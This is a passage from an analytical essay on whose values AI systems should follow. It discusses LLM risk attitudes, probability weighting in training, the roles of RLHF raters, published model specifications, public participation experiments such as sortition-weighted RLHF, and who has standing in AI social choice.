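Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all 12 models they tested were risk averse, to degrees that varied between AI companies. The models chose between investments described by average return and volatility. They had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they couldn't write out calculations, which may be why the results look less risk-neutral. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits this explanation. It found that models trained to reason came close to maximising expected value, while ordinary conversational models were harder to predict. The same user might therefore get a cautious agent or a risk-neutral one, depending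 on whether the model reasons before acting.

A model can also look bold because it underestimates a danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tries to separate boldness from underestimation by relating each decision to the model's own estimate of the risk. Asking a model to guess how people would choose isn't reliable either. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models imitated people's lottery choices less accurately in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

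Developers can change these defaults. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those targets. They also found that adding a third investment, worse than the other two in every respect, could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. A developer who sets a target should therefore check that it holds when the available options change.

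### Human probability weighting in training

Some training methods may already contain an assumption about how people treat probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people give extreme outcomes too much weight when choosing, and ordinary ones too little. Someone offered a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100 might act as if the chances were 50% and 30%.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) use human probability weighting to explain why models usually improve more when they keep producing new answers for scoring (online training) than when they learn from a fixed collection (offline training). They argue that people judge a model by what they perceive it to be capable of, and that the model's own fresh answers match this perception more closely than a fixed collection does. Common online methods also use clipping, which limits how much an update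 can gain from making a token more or less likely than before. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is a special case of a sampling rule based on human probability weighting.

They then added a similar rule to offline training and regularly updated the earlier version of the model used for comparison in training. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, the share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from just over 15% to roughly 25%, about the same as with online training. On maths problems, the new method kept accuracy at about 59% while collecting new training answers 64 times less often.

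These results are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence for the psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of a model's answers, but assumed that the curve from experiments with money applies. The method also helped with maths, where a computer checks the answers and human perception should matter little, so it may work for some other reason.

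This kind of training also does not make an agent share its user's attitude to risk, because the weighting affects how the model learns from text, not how it takes risks with someone's savings. An agent that copied its user's weighting could also copy the user's mistakes, such as overestimating the chance of winning a lottery.

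## Who may decide: designers, experts, the public or those affected

An AI agent can copy its user's attitude to risk or follow one set by its developer. Thoma's moral proxy problem concerns which of them should decide, and a similar question arises whenever a system learns from human judgments. A rater who marks an answer as harmful might be applying the company's policy, reporting a fact or casting a vote. Companies often leave the rater's role unclear, even though it affects whom they should hire and what they should do when raters disagree.

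### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they help the designers learn facts (such as whether a dose of medicine is safe) or what a community thinks (such as which words it finds offensive). Under authority, they have some right to settle the matter because they represent the wider population. Designers then have a reason to follow the raters' verdict even if they think it is wrong.

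Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a religion, and 100 raters judge whether it is offensive. Ninety say no and ten say yes, and eight of those ten belong to the religion. What the developer should make of this depends on the raters' role:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What the 90–10 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Some raters have misread the policy, and the designers can say which |
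| Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | From what you know, would this joke hurt believers? | The eight may know more than the ninety |
| Evidence of a community's views | A cross-section of the community | Would people here find this offensive? | About one person in ten objects, and the training data should keep that figure |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke? | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a majority vote, perhaps with protection for minorities |

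Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how much raters agree. This makes sense for the first two rows, where disagreement suggests that somebody is mistaken, but little sense for the other two, because people can disagree about a joke without anyone being wrong.

Coyne finds all three roles in well-known projects. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that it was learning their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which is closer to evidence. Jury learning models each rater separately, so whoever runs the system can choose which kinds of people decide and in what proportions. Coyne classes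 it as authority, although the person who picks the jury keeps a lot of the power.

Some roles undermine each other when combined. A company that recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its staff no longer has a representative panel. It may also mislead people about who is responsible by presenting its own decision as the public's. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

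Coyne therefore recommends dividing the work. Designers could decide on the chatbot's tone, people with the right knowledge could check doses, a cross-section of the community could report what it finds offensive, and a representative body could decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. This seems much better than asking one group which answer is "best". Dividing the work doesn't settle what to do with an answer that is accurate but offensive. Coyne accepts that someone then has to decide which role should take priority.

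### Where the earlier cases fit

Coyne's subject is language model raters, but the distinction can be stretched to cover the other cases:

| Case | Whose judgments enter | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| One person's behaviour | The person, and whoever decides which choices were mistakes | Evidence of what the person wants |
| Judgments of plausibility | Judges whom the developer picks | Evidence of facts |
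| Risk scores | Designers and officials, through labels and thresholds | Extension of their own views, with past records as evidence |
| Public kidney surveys | Members of the public online | Evidence of public opinion |
| US kidney policy | Mostly transplant professionals, then a committee | Evidence for the committee, which has the authority |
| Reward models | Raters, and the writers of the pretraining text | Extension or evidence for raters, and no agreed role for the writers |
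| Lives in different countries | Nobody anyone can identify | None |
| Pooled ratings | Raters, in proportion to their comparisons | Votes in the theory, but usually extension or evidence in practice |
| Agents that take risks | The user or the developer | Authority for a user whom the agent copies, otherwise extension of the developer's views |

In most of these rows, people supply evidence and someone else decides what to do with it. This is a particular problem for Ruth, the patient who keeps refusing a hip replacement. A machine that treats her refusal only as evidence of what she wants could overrule her once it had enough evidence to the contrary. Her doctor has to accept her refusal, even if sure it is a mistake, because an adult who understands the choice has authority over her own body.

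### Designers who publish their rules

Designers have a good claim to make some decisions. Coyne notes that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, and that extension makes it clear whom to blame when things go wrong. The claim is stronger if the designers publish their standards.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing a description of how the company's models should behave lets people challenge its choices. The Model Spec contains some hard rules that hold whatever a user asks, and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. Readers can use it to tell whether a strange answer is a fault or what the company intended, and they can object if it was intended. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need such a document, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value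 against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would settle all the details and people would have nothing specific to dispute.

This is an advantage over a reward model, whose values researchers have to discover by testing, and over most risk scores, whose developers rarely reveal what raises a person's score. OpenAI also says it has made many changes because of public feedback.

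Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on judgment than on rules. It explains the reasons behind the desired behaviour so that the model can handle cases no rule anticipated. It describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. The credits list Anthropic staff and several Claude models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company also sought comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

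But people outside these companies can only comment. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should relate to teenagers. Teenagers and their parents can send feedback on the update, but OpenAI has no obligation to act on it.

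Users may also be unable to follow a published document. Askell and colleagues wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that if Anthropic thought the public would find the text inaccessible, it should have written a version better suited to them.

General rules also have to be interpreted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must decide what a law means in situations its drafters never imagined. A rule against demeaning people, for example, does not settle whether a particular joke about religion breaks it. The model will interpret "demeaning" partly through what it learned in pretraining, so values that nobody chose can still affect how it applies the rule. For outsiders to check this, a company would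 have to publish many of its decisions on hard cases along with the rules.

### Experts and the true moral theory

Experts have the best claim to decide factual questions. A larger crowd is no substitute if most of its members share a misconception. Suppose 101 raters judge independently whether two medicines are safe together. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common myth lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. In that case, adding raters would make the majority even less accurate, and asking one pharmacist would be more useful than polling the crowd.

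The pharmacist's training helps less in deciding whether everyone should read a longer answer so that a few people learn about a rare drug interaction. Similarly, kidney doctors preferred to leave social factors to policymakers.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that finding moral experts would not be enough to settle these questions. Even if someone found the true moral theory and had good reason to be confident in it, they would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because thoughtful people reach different conclusions about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel concludes that we should look for principles that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about morality.

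Gabriel considers several ways to find principles for AI systems. One is to start from principles that different traditions already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. But these traditions agree most on what nobody may do to anyone, which gives an AI system little guidance on which good things to pursue. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A third is to combine people's actual views by a fair voting rule, which brings back the problems of pooled ratings.

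One objection is that fairness is also a moral idea. Gabriel assumes that people are free and equal, and not everyone accepts even that. A defender can reply that this assumption requires far less agreement than a complete moral theory does. This reply seems right for disputes about religion or the good life, but it is less convincing for disputes about whose interests count. Someone who believes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering will not think a procedure fair if it considers only what humans would accept.

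### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also look for terms that people with different values could accept, but they start from each system's role. They argue that a system should meet standards for that role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it, and that developers should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf.

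They point out that RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. A rater who checks whether an answer follows the instructions isn't reporting a personal wish. For example, a vegetarian can judge that a recipe for roast lamb is clear and correct. On this view, ratings show how well an answer meets a standard, and a developer who treats them as wishes will misread them.

In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a reasonable way to decide if the aim is to give users what they enjoy. But the writers may have a right to refuse, and asking more users about their own enjoyment would not reveal that. The researchers suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

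Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the main advantage of agreed rules as practical. Drivers can agree on which side of the road to use without agreeing on where to go, and companies can accept a rule that benefits them too without being unusually kind. An AI system that tried to satisfy the combined preferences of all humanity would need a developer willing to weigh everyone else's interests equally with its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has the incentive to do so.

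Negotiation usually favors a company that can afford lawyers and lobbyists over the people who moderate its content for low pay. Established ideas about a role can also be unjust, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say of many social norms. In 1950, for example, many managers thought that a good secretary made the coffee. The proposal is still an improvement where preferences and duties differ, as with the copyrighted stories. But it needs to explain who gets to negotiate, because "all relevant stakeholders" doesn't specify who is relevant or who decides that.

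### Asking a representative public

The most familiar argument is that a representative public should decide, because people should have a say in the rules they will have to live with. Three experiments have tried to give the public that say.

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public propose principles for a chatbot. The participants were about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and that the result was a constitution of 75 clauses. On average, each participant cast about 38 votes and so judged only around 3% of the statements.

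Anthropic's researchers turned the statements into clauses and trained an experimental model on them. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well on other tests. In 2024 Anthropic said it had taken a disability rights principle from this work for Claude 3. The public therefore had some influence, but the company chose what to adopt, and its staff led the writing of the constitution it published in 2026.

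Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative group of raters would produce a different model. They used the PRISM ratings from the 1,394 people who had given usable comparisons, and drew a panel of 145 of them by sortition, the kind of lottery used to pick citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match the American population, within limits, on seven characteristics that included age, education and religion. The lottery met those requirements while giving the people least likely to be picked as high a chance as possible.

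They trained one Llama model on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 then wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses of the public constitution, 3,000 in all, and ranked the models' answers. The panel's model beat the one trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, even though the panel had supplied only about a tenth of the comparisons. It also beat a model trained on 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had selected to represent the United States, winning 57.6% of the time. A model trained on all the raters, with each weighted by their chance of selection, beat the unweighted version only 52% of the time.

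These results suggest that the choice of raters matters, but not that the panel represented Americans. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from Britain. Matching a country's share of Catholics or graduates does not ensure that most panel members live there. The researchers also gave each panel member equal weight, while the model trained on everyone gave more weight to people who had supplied more comparisons. This difference could explain part of the gain. They trained on only one panel, and another drawn the same way might have done better or worse. An AI model wrote the questions and judged whether the answers fitted the public's principles, without any member of the public taking part.

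Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as a step towards their own proposal. They used a language model to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to three divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. From each conversation, the model extracted a value, defined as what the person thought a good adviser should pay attention to. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The researchers used these judgments to link the values in a "moral graph", with the values that most people saw as wiser at the top.

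About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked first. This is encouraging, because people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may agree on what good advice looks like. But the interviewing model put participants' values into words, and it could have steered participants while doing so. The researchers chose the three questions, and no company had promised to follow the result.

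Under Coyne's definition, a panel has authority only if the designers agree to be bound by its verdicts, including ones they dislike. None of the designers in the three experiments agreed to this. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* makes the related criticism that efforts to align AI with collective values can fall short of real democratic legitimacy. A thousand Americans also have no obvious right to write the rules for a chatbot that people use in Lagos and Jakarta, although they may have a stronger claim than a few dozen employees in San Francisco.

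### The people affected

Representative samples contain few members of small groups, who may have the most to lose. If a majority vote decides whether the joke about religion is acceptable, the ten who object will lose, and they would lose again on every similar joke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore see a case for giving more weight to the people whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. For example, if most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a model trained on the majority's verdicts will learn to repeat it. The researchers suggest that in cases of serious disagreement, developers might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

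That last suggestion goes too far as a general rule. A church could use it to stop a chatbot from describing abuse by its clergy, and the most easily offended person would decide for everyone. The people affected may also want opposite things. A bail decision, for example, matters greatly to both the defendant and a neighbour the defendant has threatened.

The people affected have the strongest claim to a say when they provide evidence. Eight believers who explain why a joke about their religion hurts can tell a developer something that ninety people outside it may never have noticed, and the developer can learn from them without giving them a veto. When those affected disagree, someone who isn't on either side usually has to decide, as a judge does in court.

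### Those with no say

All of these proposals need a list of people to consult, and Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that no method of consultation can supply it. Before they can count anyone's views, designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They cannot avoid these ethical choices by consulting society or leaving the details to a sufficiently clever AI, because even a vote on who may vote needs a list of voters. American women, for instance, got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

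In Baum's example, a self-driving car can go faster, which suits its passengers, or slower, which uses less energy. Suppose that on one trip the extra speed is worth $2 to the passenger, but the added pollution does $1.50 of harm to other people alive today and $1.50 to people not yet born. A car designed to count only its passenger's interests will speed up, and so will a car designed to count those of everyone alive, because the benefit still exceeds the harm by 50 cents. The car will slow down only if it is designed to count future people too, which brings the harm to $3. Learning the passenger's wishes more accurately would not change any of these choices, and a method with low distortion guarantees a good average only for the people it includes.

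Many people, like those outside the car, are affected by AI systems but have little or no say in them. A tenant may never use a landlord's system for screening applicants, and someone who lives on a quiet street has no say when a navigation app learns that drivers like it as a shortcut. Children are a larger group, since about a quarter of all people are under 15. Parents can speak for them to some extent, but a 14-year-old and a parent may have very different views about what a chatbot should keep private.

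Future people can't rate anything, and people alive today tend to care more about themselves than about them. Baum thinks an AI system would therefore probably neglect future people unless its designers gave them standing from the start. But future people could vastly outnumber us. If there were 99 of them for every person alive now, and each person had an equal vote, the living would have 1% of the votes on how to run their own world. Somebody would also have to guess what the future people wanted, and would therefore hold most of the power.

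Having a say is different from having one's interests counted. Askell and colleagues draw this distinction for Claude, which they say should act on behalf of the companies and users it works for but also give weight to the interests of others, such as third parties in a conversation. A chatbot can take a baby's safety into account even though the baby can't instruct it, and it could consider animals' interests in the same way. If a farmer asks for the cheapest way to house hens, raters will judge whether the answer helps the farmer, and the hens' discomfort will matter only as much as the raters or the company's rules make it matter. Counting the interests of those who can't take part is a sensible way to protect them, but they depend entirely on other people to decide how much those interests count.

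Giving more people a say can also create new reasons to influence what they think. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that if AI systems follow society's combined values, someone who wants to control them could try to change those values. Baum notes that, in the extreme, they could try to change who belongs to society, through policies on births or even genocide.

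### Research that does not say whose values

Designers have to decide who has standing, but they can do so without mentioning it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at how often researchers leave this decision unstated. They began with four influential papers on training models from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two team members read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

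The review found that 79% of the papers did not define or describe what they meant by values, and 91% did not name a particular group whose values a model should follow. Most papers (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. Instead of consulting people, some papers used language models as raters or simulated the humans.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Smart and colleagues put the average agreement between readers at about 85%, but their figures for 15 questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Two people who each said "no" to 79% of the papers at random would agree 67% of the time, so 75% is only modestly better than chance. The choice of starting papers also favoured work on RLHF, where preferences are the usual data, and the search covered papers only up to 2024. *Understanding the Process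 of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, also identifies a need for a more precise definition of value alignment.

A paper on a training method arguably doesn't need a theory of value if whoever uses the method later chooses openly whose judgments to rely on, just as a paper on a new ballot box doesn't need to say who should vote. This argument is weaker when researchers also release a dataset or a reward model, because other developers may then build on judgments from people they know nothing about. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters.
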